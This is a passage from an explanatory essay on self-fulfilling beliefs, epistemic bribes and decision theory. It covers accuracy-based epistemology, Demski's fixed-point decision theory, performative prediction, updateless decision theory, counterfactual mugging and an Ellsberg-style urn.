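| Alice (promotion) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob (leap) | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Emily (visible child) | 0 | 1 |

In some cases, no credence is rational. If Alice's boss were certain to promote her when her credence that she would be promoted was below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise, she would always know of a more accurate credence than her own. Konek and Levinstein regard this as Alice's bad luck, and they describe a practical choice with the same structure.

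They also give a reason to think that only states matter for epistemic rationality. Many acts make people's beliefs more accurate, including building a particle collider and reading a sister's diary. Someone who doesn't read the diary may miss some true beliefs, but they aren't epistemically irrational for leaving it alone. They see no reason to treat the act of adopting a credence differently. Judging that act by the accuracy it produces is a practical evaluation, even if the agent wants only accuracy.

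Acts and states also differ because an agent may be able to reach the same state in different ways. Suppose Emily has two mental switches that both put her in the bribed state. If she uses the first, the children respond to her credence as before, and her loss is 1. If she uses the second, each child has a 0.5 chance of coming out whatever her credence is, and her expected loss is 6. So we can't assign a value to "adopting these credences" without saying how she adopts them.

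Konek and Levinstein can therefore accept that updating is an act. But on their account, the quality of the act doesn't determine whether the resulting belief is rational. They say epistemic rationality concerns "where or where not to be, not what to do".

### Does belief still aim at truth?

The standard explanation for why accuracy matters is that belief aims at truth. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, argues that this explanation doesn't support rules that ignore the effects of belief. In her example, which is much like Bob's, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Before you heard this, your credence in success given this was 0.5, so conditionalization takes you to 0.5. On both the causal and evidential versions of expected accuracy, you should instead become certain of success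 or certain of failure.

Carr gives three reasons to think the evidence can support a credence of 0.5. You might know from experience, or from a brain scan, that you are the sort of person who stays unsure in such situations. The teacher's information is also symmetrical between success and failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

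Greaves and Wallace could prove that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy because they used fixed weights. Carr objects that the resulting number isn't the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs. If your credence that you'll do the handstand is 0.5, the fixed-weight calculation gives certainty of success an expected loss of 0.5. But you know that if you were certain, you would succeed and your loss would be zero. When you know a quantity's value, its expected value should equal it. The calculation gives 0.5 instead of zero because it includes worlds in which you fail, and in those worlds you were never certain of success.

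We can compare a credence function, treated as a mathematical object, with the truth in a world where nobody has those credences. But Carr argues that it makes no sense to ask how good an act is in a world where nobody performs it. If she is right, the standard proof ranks functions rather than acts of updating, and we still need to know why a person should adopt the highest-ranked function.

This problem arises even without unusual children or yoga teachers, because a change in your credences always changes some facts about you. Suppose you are 50% confident that tomorrow your credence in rain will be exactly 0.7. If it is 0.7 tomorrow, your loss on that question is zero if you are certain of it and 0.25 if you are still at 50%. But if we calculate with today's fixed weights, staying at 50% has the lower expected loss, 0.25 compared with 0.5 for certainty.

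Rules that take the effects of belief into account also have a problem, because they can require credences that violate the laws of probability. Carr adapts an argument by Michael Caie to a handstand that you will do if and only if your credence that you will do it is at most 0.5. The most accurate option is to have a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, for a loss of 0.25. Any pair of credences that adds up to 1 has a loss of at least 0.5. Caie concludes that rational people must sometimes violate the laws of probability. Carr thinks it is better to keep conditionalization and the laws of probability and accept that rational belief doesn't aim at accuracy. She admits that the fixed-weight rules then need a new justification, which she doesn't have.

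Konek and Levinstein reply that epistemic norms do help us get accurate beliefs, but only by having us fit our beliefs to the world. They think we should do this even when we could get a closer match by using our beliefs to change the world. They compare this to buying a birthday present. You could guarantee that your partner wants your gift by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she already wants is less certain to work, but it is a better way to choose gifts.

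The analogy works well for Emily, because the child is on the grass whatever she believes. It works less well for Bob, because he has no fixed chance of success for his credence about the leap to fit until he has that credence. On Konek and Levinstein's account, any credence about the leap is rational for Bob, so they can't object to his new credence if he ignores conditionalization and moves from 0.5 to 1.

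Carr raises a similar problem for James Joyce, who also separates acts from states. If you become certain that you will do the handstand, nothing is wrong with the resulting state. Any fault must lie in the act of reaching it, but that act maximizes accuracy. We therefore can't avoid the conflict by praising the act and criticising the state. A theory of rational states can explain Emily's mistake, but not how Bob should update.

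Another way to resist bribes is to ask whether the agent could sensibly act on the belief. Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, imagines that you have strong evidence that you will use your toothbrush again. If you became convinced that you wouldn't, you would throw it away, which would make your belief true. Marxen proposes that a belief is rational for you only if it is also rational to act as if it is probably true. You have no good reason to throw away the toothbrush, so the belief isn't rational for you.

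The same test would count against Emily's denial that the child is there, since she shouldn't act on it by riding a bicycle across the grass. Not everyone would accept the test. Derek Parfit, for example, held that whether an act is rational depends on the beliefs the person actually has. Marxen also lists Pettigrew, Joyce and Caie among those whose versions of epistemic decision theory imply that high credences can be rational in self-fulfilling cases.

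### Correcting a mistake

Blackwell and Drucker take epistemic acts more literally. On their account, the agent uses her epistemic values and current credences to evaluate a change of credence. They argue that if we treat belief change this way, we can't require accuracy scores to be proper.

Their argument concerns an agent that has updated badly. Suppose the umbrella-carrier sees "low" and tries to conditionalize, but mistakenly adopts a credence of 0.9 in rain. Once it realizes its mistake, it seems rational for it to move to 0.632, the credence it would have had if it had conditionalized correctly. But calculated with its current credence, the expected Brier loss is 0.09 for staying at 0.9 and 0.16 for moving. Any strictly proper score gives the same ranking, so by this standard the agent is not permitted to correct itself.

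Blackwell and Drucker argue that when an agent discovers the slip, conditionalizing on this new evidence works only if the agent already had suitable credences about what to believe after such a slip. They don't think rationality requires agents to foresee all their own mistakes.

They also compare belief with intention. People sometimes intend to do something that isn't best by their own standards, perhaps because they are lazy or weak-willed, and we want to be able to criticise them for it. We couldn't if we accepted only utility functions that made every possible intention the best one. They think requiring proper scores makes the same mistake about credences.

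The example of the slip shows a problem, but giving up proper scores wouldn't fix it. Under plain distance, an agent at 0.9 should move to 1, which is even further from 0.632. And if the agent had slipped all the way to certainty of rain, it should stay there under every score that counts a credence as better when it is closer to the truth. The problem seems to come from using the mistaken credence to evaluate its own replacement. An engineer who found that a robot's state estimator had misfired would rerun the calculation without using the faulty credence to judge the new result.

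Blackwell and Drucker discuss an epistemic bribe offered to Clara, an atheist scientist with good evidence for her atheism. A religious organization will fund her research, and so give her many new true beliefs, but only if she becomes a sincere Christian. Blackwell and Drucker think epistemic decision theory can imply that converting would get Clara more of what she wants epistemically, while epistemology implies that she ought not to believe in God on her evidence. They see the same division between decision theory and ethics, since we can use decision theory to identify a murderer's best option without approving of murder.

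On this view, updating can be an act in the full sense, but proving that conditionalization is the best such act would not show that it leads to justified beliefs. This undermines the original purpose of epistemic decision theory, which was to derive norms of belief from the value of accuracy.

Treating updating as fixed machinery would protect Emily from the bribe, because she would see the child and believe it was there. But a designer would still have to choose that machinery. If the designer cared only about the total accuracy of her beliefs and knew she would spend her life in gardens like this one, the designer would have the same reason to make her unable to believe in the child on the grass.

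## Must choice come before belief when believing changes the outcome?

The child is on the grass whatever Emily believes, but Bob can't work out what he should believe by studying the chasm, because any credence he adopts becomes correct once he adopts it. He still clearly prefers some credences to others, since he wants to reach the other side. Some researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, conclude from such cases that a theory of rational belief has to include choice from the start.

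### Magic that works only for believers

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defended this view in early 2018, in the discussion of his essay *Knowledge is Freedom*. The essay defines knowledge by what an agent can choose. An agent knows a fact if, whenever it could follow either of two policies, it could also follow the policy that switches between them according to that fact. The umbrella-carrier could always take the umbrella or always leave it, whatever the barometer reads. It knows the reading if it could also take the umbrella on "low" and leave it on "high".

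On this definition, an agent with two or more possible acts can't know which one it will perform. If the agent knew, it could follow the policy of taking the umbrella if it is going to leave the umbrella behind, and leaving the umbrella behind if it is going to take it, but nobody can carry out that policy.

In the discussion, Garrabrant wrote that decision theory has to come either before the theory of belief or simultaneously with it. He imagined a world in which you can use magic if and only if you believe you can, and said that in that world you should believe it. But if fixed machinery computes your credences first, without regard to what you want, and your decision procedure only receives the result, you will believe in magic only if your prior happened to favour it. Garrabrant therefore thinks that an agent's decision system should interact with its belief system or sit inside it.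 The office robot has the arrangement he argues against, because its state estimator is separate.

Another participant replied that decision theory is for worlds where an agent's outcomes depend only on its decisions. If outcomes can also depend on an agent's internal state, no decision theory can be optimal, because agents can do worse simply for using it. For example, a demon could pay £1,000 to everyone except expected utility maximizers. Switching to a rival theory would help against this demon, but not against one that refused to pay agents who used the rival.

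This reply shows that no theory does best in every possible world, but that is a weak reason to ignore the magical world. The magic there depends on a single credence, which agents with quite different theories could adopt. Less exotic cases are also common, such as a speaker who stumbles over her talk because she doubts it will go well.

When asked for other arguments, Garrabrant gave four, one of which concerns agents that choose by proving what would follow from each option. Suppose such an agent can take £5 or £10, and it first proves that it will take the £5. In classical logic a false statement implies anything, so the agent can also prove that if it takes the £10, it will get nothing. It compares £5 with nothing and takes the £5, which makes what it first proved true. Garrabrant thinks these *spurious counterfactuals* come from the agent having a proof of what it will do before it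 has decided.

He also thinks decision theory should justify any particular way of forming beliefs, and he cites *complete class theorems* as a model. Roughly, these theorems show that if no alternative to a strategy does at least as well in every state and better in some, an expected-utility maximizer with some prior could have chosen that strategy. Jesse Clifton and a co-author object that such theorems require an agent only to behave as if it were Bayesian and don't specify how it decides. If that is right, the theorems can't show where in the agent updating should happen.

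Another of Garrabrant's reasons comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and erase her memory of each waking. Philosophers disagree about what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. Garrabrant would drop the word "belief" and ask which gambles she should accept. His last reason is that agents have to decide what to think about, so their decisions influence their beliefs. His critic found this argument and the one about proofs strong, but thought the other two only supported choosing a policy in advance.

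### Beliefs as functions

Abram Demski's *FixDT* presents a formal decision theory for worlds like the magical one. The name, which he credits to Garrabrant, stands for "fixed-point decision theory". The theory starts with a function b from probability distributions to probability distributions, where b(p) is what the agent thinks the probabilities would be if it settled on the credences p. Demski uses b instead of an ordinary prior because an agent with a prior is already committed to whatever that prior implies about magic.

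For the weather, b(p) is constant at 0.3, whatever the agent's credence in rain. For Bob, b(p) = p, and for Alice, whose boss dislikes confidence, b(p) = 1 − p.

The agent then settles on credences that meet two constraints. By the *epistemic constraint*, p must be a *fixed point* of b, a value that b maps to itself. Any other credence would refute itself, because by adopting it the agent would give itself reason to think it wrong. By the *instrumental constraint*, p must have the highest expected utility of all the fixed points. In symbols,

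$$p^* = \underset{p\,:\,b(p)=p}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_p[U].$$

The umbrella-carrier on the stairs has only one fixed point, 0.3, so it has nothing to choose. Alice also has only one, at 0.5. For Bob, every credence about the leap is a fixed point, and every one is also rational on Konek and Levinstein's account. Under the instrumental constraint, however, he should pick 1. Emily can't have credence 0 that there is a child on the grass, however large the bribe, because 0 isn't a fixed point.

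Demski requires b to be continuous, which guarantees that a fixed point exists, where b(p) = p. With a single proposition, b(p) always lies between 0 and 1, so the difference b(p) − p is zero or more when p is 0, and zero or less when p is 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p, and that p is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to many propositions, given a technical condition on the set of distributions.

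If b is not continuous, it may have no fixed point. For example, the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 0.5" is true if the agent's credence is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so b jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and never equals p. Demski would replace the jump with a very steep slope, which gives a fixed point close to 0.5. His defense is that b represents the agent's own view of how its beliefs form, and he treats continuity as a limit on its self-knowledge. That is plausible for people, who can't tell a credence of 0.4999 from one of 0.5001, but less convincing for a program that can read its stored credence exactly.

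### Choosing to believe in magic

Suppose that magic works with chance 3p² − 2p³ for someone who believes to degree p that it will.

| Credence adopted | Chance that magic works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 |
| 1 | 1 |

The difference between the chance and the credence is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 - p = p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1),$$

which is zero at 0, 0.5 and 1. These are the fixed points. Between 0 and 0.5 magic works less often than the believer expects, and between 0.5 and 1 it works more often.

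If an agent with credence 0.6 moves to the resulting chance of 0.648, the chance rises to 0.716. If the agent keeps adjusting, its credence goes through 0.716, 0.803 and 0.899 towards 1. An agent that starts at 0.4 moves towards 0 in the same way. The fixed points at 0 and 1 therefore *attract* nearby credences, and the one at 0.5 *repels* them.

If the magic is worth 10 units of utility when it works and 0 when it fails, the three fixed points have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10, so the agent adopts a credence of 1. If it wanted the magic to fail, it would adopt a credence of 0. The agent compares the fixed points directly, so it can choose 1 even if adjusting its credence step by step from its starting point would have led to 0.

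Bernard Williams's argument against believing at will has little force here, because it concerned beliefs acquired whether or not they were true. An agent that became certain of magic because it wanted magic can remember doing so, and it knows the belief is true.

### What the epistemic constraint costs

In other worlds, the constraint keeps the agent from getting magic as often as it could. Suppose the chance is 0.2 + 0.6p. The only fixed point is 0.5, so magic works half the time for an agent that follows Demski's theory. If the agent could make itself certain, magic would work 80% of the time. With magic still worth 10, the agent gives up 3 units of expected utility to keep its credence correct. Under this theory, then, an agent should believe in what it wants only when the belief would be exactly right.

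The agent's commitment to fixed points does not follow from a wish to be accurate either. In this weaker magical world, the expected Brier loss of a credence p is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p). The loss is 0.2 for certainty of success or of failure, and 0.25 at the fixed point, the highest for any credence. An agent that minimized its expected loss would therefore become certain of success while knowing that the chance of success was 0.8, or certain of failure while knowing that it was 0.2.

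The Brier score is strictly proper, but propriety is defined relative to fixed probabilities. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster can't influence the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, drops this assumption and shows that strictly proper scores can then reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

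Better scoring rules can only partly solve this problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that if a prediction has bounded influence, scoring rules for yes-or-no questions can bring the best report as close as we like to a fixed point, but that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers. In their simulations, predictions chosen to maximize their scores were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. Experts do report fixed points if they judge each report by the probabilities it produces but treat those probabilities as fixed, a standard called *performative stability*. This resembles the fixed-weight evaluation that Konek and Levinstein defend for belief states, so the dispute about fixed weights applies here too. Demski instead imposes the epistemic constraint as a separate requirement.

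### Acting by predicting

An agent that follows Demski's theory seems to decide twice, once when it settles on its credences and again when it uses them to choose an act. Demski finds this inelegant and removes the second decision by connecting acts directly to credences. Suppose a robot's motor starts whenever the robot's credence that the motor will start is above 0.75. Credences of 1 and 0 are both fixed points. If the robot does better with the motor on, it settles on 1, and the motor starts without a further choice.

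The umbrella-carrier could work the same way. After a "low" reading, its arm picks up the umbrella if the carrier is confident that it will take the umbrella. Certainty of taking the umbrella and certainty of leaving it are both fixed points, with expected utilities of about 5.3 and 3.7. The carrier settles on the first, and its arm picks up the umbrella. Its credence in rain is 0.632 at both points, because the arm has no effect on the weather.

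In this picture, acts are the parts of the world that respond to the agent's credences, rather than a separate category. Demski compares his fingers, which respond to what he expects them to type, to troops who go where their general expects them to go. He writes, "The decision lives inside the computation of probabilities." The model can also include observations if the function b is a weighted average of several functions, one of which pulls the agent's credences towards whatever a sensor reports. Under some further assumptions, giving that function unlimited weight has the same effect as conditionalizing.

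*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* discusses accounts by David Velleman, Isaac Levi and James Joyce that explain why our choices seem free using only ordinary beliefs about our own acts. For Velleman, you are free to believe any of several things about what you will do next, because whichever you believe will come true.

Demski's theory makes choice come before credences, as Garrabrant wanted, but not before b, which the agent treats as its best account of how the world reacts to its credences. If the agent could choose b based on the utility it would then expect, it could adopt a b under which all its wishes come true. The agent also doesn't choose the procedure that finds and compares fixed points. So some fixed machinery remains, one level above the credences. Demski lists the case where the world reacts to b itself as an open problem, since repeating his solution at that level would start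 an infinite regress.

### Good fixed points the agent never finds

The theory can do without acts only if the agent learns which things respond to its credences. Otherwise the designer must write into b that the motor follows the robot's credence about it, which is much like giving the robot a list of acts. Demski doubts that an agent could learn this in general, though he only sketches his reasons and doesn't claim to prove it impossible.

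The difficulty is that the agent sees only what happens, not the probabilities or what would have happened at a different credence. Suppose b averages several hypotheses about how the world reacts to the agent's credence, and a hypothesis gains weight when it would have moved that credence towards what then occurred. At a fixed point of the true hypothesis, that hypothesis leaves the credence unchanged, so it gains no weight.

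Demski describes a false hypothesis that exploits this by moving every credence halfway towards a bad fixed point. In the magic example with chance 3p² − 2p³, it would move 0.6 to 0.3 and 1 to 0.5. If the true hypothesis has less than 80% of the weight, the average of the two has only one fixed point, at 0. The agent settles there and the magic fails. Both hypotheses predicted failure with certainty, so neither loses weight, and the agent may never discover that magic was available.

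With 90% of the weight on the true hypothesis, the agent does much better. The average has fixed points at 0, 0.56 and 0.94, and the agent picks 0.94. Magic then works about 99% of the time. The true hypothesis predicted this rate, while the false one predicted 47%, so the false one soon loses its remaining weight. The agent's credence climbs towards 1.

An ordinary agent can also miss a wonderful act by never trying it, but it can try the act as an experiment even if it expects little benefit. Under the epistemic constraint, however, an agent can't try out a credence of 1 unless it already thinks 1 is a fixed point.

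Demski notes a similar problem in proposals to make decisions using prediction markets. A trader with enough money can bet that an option will turn out badly, so that nobody takes it, and then get the stake back because the prediction was never tested. A remedy exists for such markets, but Demski has no specific proposal for combining it with his theory.

He is more hopeful about fixed points that attract. When the agent's credence is near an attracting fixed point, the resulting probability is even nearer, so hypotheses that push the credence towards that point gain weight. Such hypotheses lose weight near a repelling fixed point, such as 0.5 in the magic example. At a credence of 0.55, magic works 57% of the time, so the agent's experience favours hypotheses that would move its credence further from 0.5.

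Losing the fixed point at 0.5 does not harm the agent here, because it prefers 1. In other cases the attracting fixed points are terrible and the repelling ones are good. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. Its honest reporters keep correcting their numbers upwards, so their forecasts drift away from the forecast of few runs that would have been both true and best for everyone.

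### Optimistic predictions

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, also treats movements as responses to an agent's predictions of them, but it skews those predictions towards success. This could turn good fixed points into attracting ones. Demski considers putting the skew in the motor, so that it responds to a credence of 0.5 by taking the better action more than half the time. The motor would then need to compute which action was better, and if the skew were strong enough, the motor would be making the decision itself, as in classical decision theory. The skew could instead go into the agent's credences. For example, the news network could cut every forecast by 10%, but its forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could undo the cut.

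Richard Ngo, who also takes up the idea of acts as self-fulfilling predictions, has sketched a model of agents as webs of beliefs. Each belief is usually consistent with its neighbours, but the whole web need not be. In his example, a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 25%, so her credence in winning is 12%. If we treat winning as a goal and raise that credence to 28%, she can restore consistency by raising her credence that she will train to 75%, which makes her more likely to train. But she should simply train, and the only justification for the 75% is that we chose 28%. If we had raised her credence in winning above 36%, she could have restored consistency only by believing something false about the benefits of training.

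Ngo's solution is to replace fixed goals with *drives*, which push some credences upwards while evidence holds others in place. Evidence largely fixes the runner's beliefs about the effects of training. Her credence that she will train can move freely, because believing she will train makes her train, so even a small drive towards winning can raise it close to 1. *an informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, written under Ngo's mentorship, similarly defines an agent's goals as events that she considers likely, but only if she acts to bring them about.

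Ngo wants drives to be arbitrarily small in a fully rational agent, so that they don't distort its other beliefs. He admits that his agents may get stuck, because they have no mechanism for jumping to the best fixed point. In the magic example, this can happen to an agent that starts with a credence of 0 and repeatedly moves to the chance that magic would work given its current credence, plus a small constant push from its drive. If the push is about 0.096 or less, the agent's credence never passes 0.5 and settles at a low value, even though magic would certainly work if the agent fully believed in it.

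## Could an agent choose one policy and never update?

On the stairs, the umbrella-carrier could decide what to do after each reading, then do it with its credence in rain still at 0.3. With two acts and two readings, it has four possible policies. The table shows how much each reading contributes to each policy's value, calculated with the agent's prior.

| Policy | From "low" | From "high" | Expected utility |
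|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Never take it | 1.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Take it only on "low" | 2.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Take it only on "high" | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella only on "low", which is also what an agent that conditionalizes does. The value of a policy is a sum with one term for each reading, so the agent can maximize each term separately. For "low", the two possible terms are 2.0 and 1.4. These are the expected utilities that an updated agent would calculate, 5.3 and 3.7, multiplied by the 0.38 probability of that reading. Multiplying both by the same probability doesn't change which is larger, so both methods choose the same act.

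Updating therefore looks like a way to compute only the line of the policy the agent needs now, much as a belief state lets the office robot avoid storing a whole policy tree.

The match can extend to credences. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai describes a program that predicts the colour of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls. Without updating, the program looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average log score over all possible orders of the balls. The best function returns the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red. An agent that conditionalized would have the same credences.

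*How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) returns to Brown's theorem. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that follows a policy and an agent that updates must act alike. As before, the agent has to know which readings it might get and have a prior credence in each, and its choice of policy must not affect the weather or the needle. It also has to rank policies by expected utility with a single prior, and the utility of an act in a given state can't depend on what the agent would have done after a different reading. If any of these assumptions fails, the two agents may act differently.

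### Paying after the coin has landed

In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted a problem called *Counterfactual Mugging* on the forum LessWrong. Omega, who is completely honest and predicts your choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for £100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you £10,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Omega now tells you that the coin landed heads and asks for the money.

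| | Heads | Tails | Value by the prior | Value after learning "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After heads, an agent that updates ignores the tails column and refuses to pay, while an agent that follows the best policy pays. They disagree because what an agent receives after tails depends on what it would do after heads, so it can't maximize the payoff in each column separately.

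Omega doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. If it predicts correctly with probability a, being a payer is worth 5,000a − 50 and being a refuser is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is the better policy whenever a is above 0.505.

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents using causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, although both would agree if asked early enough. The evidential agent would agree at any time before it learned how the coin had landed, because it treats its answer as evidence of what Omega predicted. The causal agent would agree only before Omega had examined it, since after that its answer can't affect the prediction. Both agents lack *dynamic consistency*, which means still wanting to carry out the plan you preferred at the start.

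The umbrella-carrier who stays at 0.3 after "low" also abandons a plan, but it has failed to conditionalize. The causal and evidential agents break the plan after heads because they have conditionalized correctly.

### Updateless decision theory

An *updateless agent* picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and does not re-evaluate it on new evidence. Dai, who proposed the first theory of this kind, imagines the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that runs it, perhaps in several places. After heads, the world runs the agent's program to get its answer to Omega. After tails, Omega runs the same program, or one that always gives the same answers, to predict what the agent would have said. The agent's choice of answer therefore determines what happens in both cases.

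McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the later version of the theory in a formula. Let f be a policy, E a possible history of the world, U(E) its utility and M(f, E) the probability the agent gives to E if it implements f. The agent computes

$$f^* = \underset{f}{\mathrm{argmax}} \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

before it receives any input. When an input X arrives, it returns f\*(X). If it remembers f\*, it never has to calculate another expected utility.

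The agent still uses what it observes, because the observation determines which line of the policy it carries out. But unlike an agent that conditionalizes, it doesn't assign zero weight to the histories that the observation rules out.

Dai's original version chose only a response to the input it had received, and he later found a flaw in this. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of £10 or £20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should take £20 whichever way the coin lands. But if it has a credence of only 0.2 that its simulated self chooses £20, its expected payoff is £4 from choosing £20 and £8 from choosing £10, so it takes £10. The simulated agent may reason the same way. An agent that compares whole policies picks "£20 on either side" because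 that policy pays £20.

### Should the agent pay?

On average, payers do far better than refusers. A critic can object that this average doesn't help someone who already knows that the coin landed heads. But in a variant of the problem, Omega asks for £100 on either result, then pays £10,000 if you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Payers end up with £9,900 and refusers with nothing, whichever way the coin lands.

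An agent that updates might reply that it would pay in this variant. If it knows that it gives the same answer whichever way the coin lands, its payment is evidence that Omega will reward it. This reply is harder to defend if Omega asks for £200 after tails, because an agent willing to pay £100 might refuse to pay £200.

Threats raise the same issue without a perfect predictor. Suppose a woman says that she will hunt down anyone who steals from her, and a man then steals something small. Pursuing him would now leave her worse off than letting it go, so it is irrational under standard game theory. But he might never have stolen from someone known to carry out her threats. According to LessWrong's account of updateless decision theory, she should be someone who carries out her threats if people rarely steal from such a person, since she will seldom have to carry them out.

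The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this way of judging rationality in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which criticises a closely related theory. In one of his cases, you can see into two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, because you are certain to get $1,000 more than by taking only the second. People who take only the second box usually end up rich, but he doesn't think that makes their choice rational.

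The discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong includes a reversed version of the problem. No-mega is as reliable as Omega but never asks for anything, and it gives you £10,000 if it predicts that you would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a magic box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega, who tosses the coin as before. A policy of paying Omega is worth £4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth £10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

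Suppose Omega comes out of the box and the coin lands heads. An updateless agent now knows it hasn't met No-mega, but if p was 0.5, it still refuses to pay because of the money No-mega would have given it. So the theory does not always favour paying, and its recommendation may depend on the prior probability of creatures the agent knows it hasn't met. Someone who finds it odd to pay because of a coin outcome that didn't happen may find this at least as odd.

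The prior also has to cover mathematics, because Omega could use a hard mathematical claim instead of a coin. An updateless agent would then need a prior from before it knew whether the claim was true, even if it has since seen the proof. LessWrong's account treats this kind of uncertainty as an unsolved problem for the theory. An agent that updates needs only its present credences, which already reflect whatever it has proved.

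An agent might also care only about what happens in the actual world. After heads, it would not care what it would have received after tails. These values seem consistent at any one moment, but before the toss the agent would want its later self to pay, because either result might turn out to be the actual one.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise that keeps the ordinary theory of choice and adds a separate consideration, "cooperating with your past self", which leads to the same recommendations. On this view, you pay Omega for much the same reason you keep a promise. A critic can accept that reason without accepting that paying is the best act given your present credences.

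### The best act and the best policy

Some people think the two sides are answering different questions. On this view, refusing is the best act once the coin has landed heads, and paying is part of the best policy. If they are right, the two sides may not disagree.

A defender of updatelessness can object that this leaves out how the agent came to be in the situation. Someone designing an agent would want to know how a decision procedure performs over the whole problem. In counterfactual mugging, that includes Omega's prediction, which depends on how the agent decides. Over many tosses, a design that pays averages £4,950 per toss, while one that refuses averages nothing. If we judge only the moment after heads, we count the payer's losses but not its gains.

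This approach also shows that a problem may not apply to every agent. In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Causal decision theory tells the agent to smoke if it enjoys smoking. But if everyone in the test used causal decision theory, they would all smoke, and smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion. The problem's statistics can't be correct for these agents, so it seems unfair to fault their theory for how it handles the problem. Counterfactual mugging doesn't have this flaw, because the coin lands heads half the time whether the agent is one who pays or one who refuses.

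Someone who favours updating could propose a stricter test that also requires the agent to have correct credences when Omega only imagines asking it for money. An agent facing the request should then think it equally likely that the coin landed heads and the request is real, or that the coin landed tails and the request is part of Omega's prediction. If the agent cares about what the real agent receives, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or 4,950. According to LessWrong's account, causal and evidential agents who reason this way can also end up paying. The dispute is therefore partly about what the agent learns from the request and partly about whether it should update.

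The design argument also assumes that the agent after heads and the agent after tails share a purpose. This is plausible, since we normally expect the parts of an agent to work together, and advice that sets them against each other seems bad. But an agent that cares only about the actual world rejects this assumption. The designer also has to supply a prior, and a policy that is best under one prior may be poor under another.

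### An urn with unknown proportions

Even without a predictor, the policy an agent would choose in advance can differ from the choice it would make after updating. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, adapt an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells you whether it is yellow. If it is, you win a prize. If not, you bet on black or red and win the prize if you are right.

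Suppose an agent doesn't think it has enough information to settle on a single prior. It uses every prior that gives black a probability of 1/3 and red anything from 0 to 2/3, and it values each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Hanany and Klibanoff use a narrower range, but the reasoning is the same. If the prize is worth 1, the bets compare as follows.

| Bet if the ball isn't yellow | Value in advance | Worst case | Value after "not yellow" | Worst case |
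|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2/3 by every prior | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

The agent plans to bet on red, because that bet wins on red or yellow, which together make up 80 of the 120 balls. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditionalizes each of its priors. Black now has a probability of 1 under the prior that gave red a probability of 0, and 1/3 under the prior that gave red 2/3. The agent now prefers to bet on black.

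The reversal happens because a plan's worst case can't be calculated separately for each piece of evidence and then added up. A prior that gives red a low probability gives yellow a high one, so when the agent evaluates the whole plan, the likely wins from yellow offset the unlikely wins from red. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, it no longer counts the wins from yellow, and the possibility that there are no red balls looks much worse.

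Learning can therefore harm this agent. If it must bet without hearing whether the ball is yellow, it chooses red and has a guaranteed 2/3. If it hears first, it will switch to black, a choice it values in advance at only 1/3. If it foresees the switch, it should prefer not to hear, even though the information is free. Good's theorem rules out such a preference for agents with a single prior who maximize expected utility.

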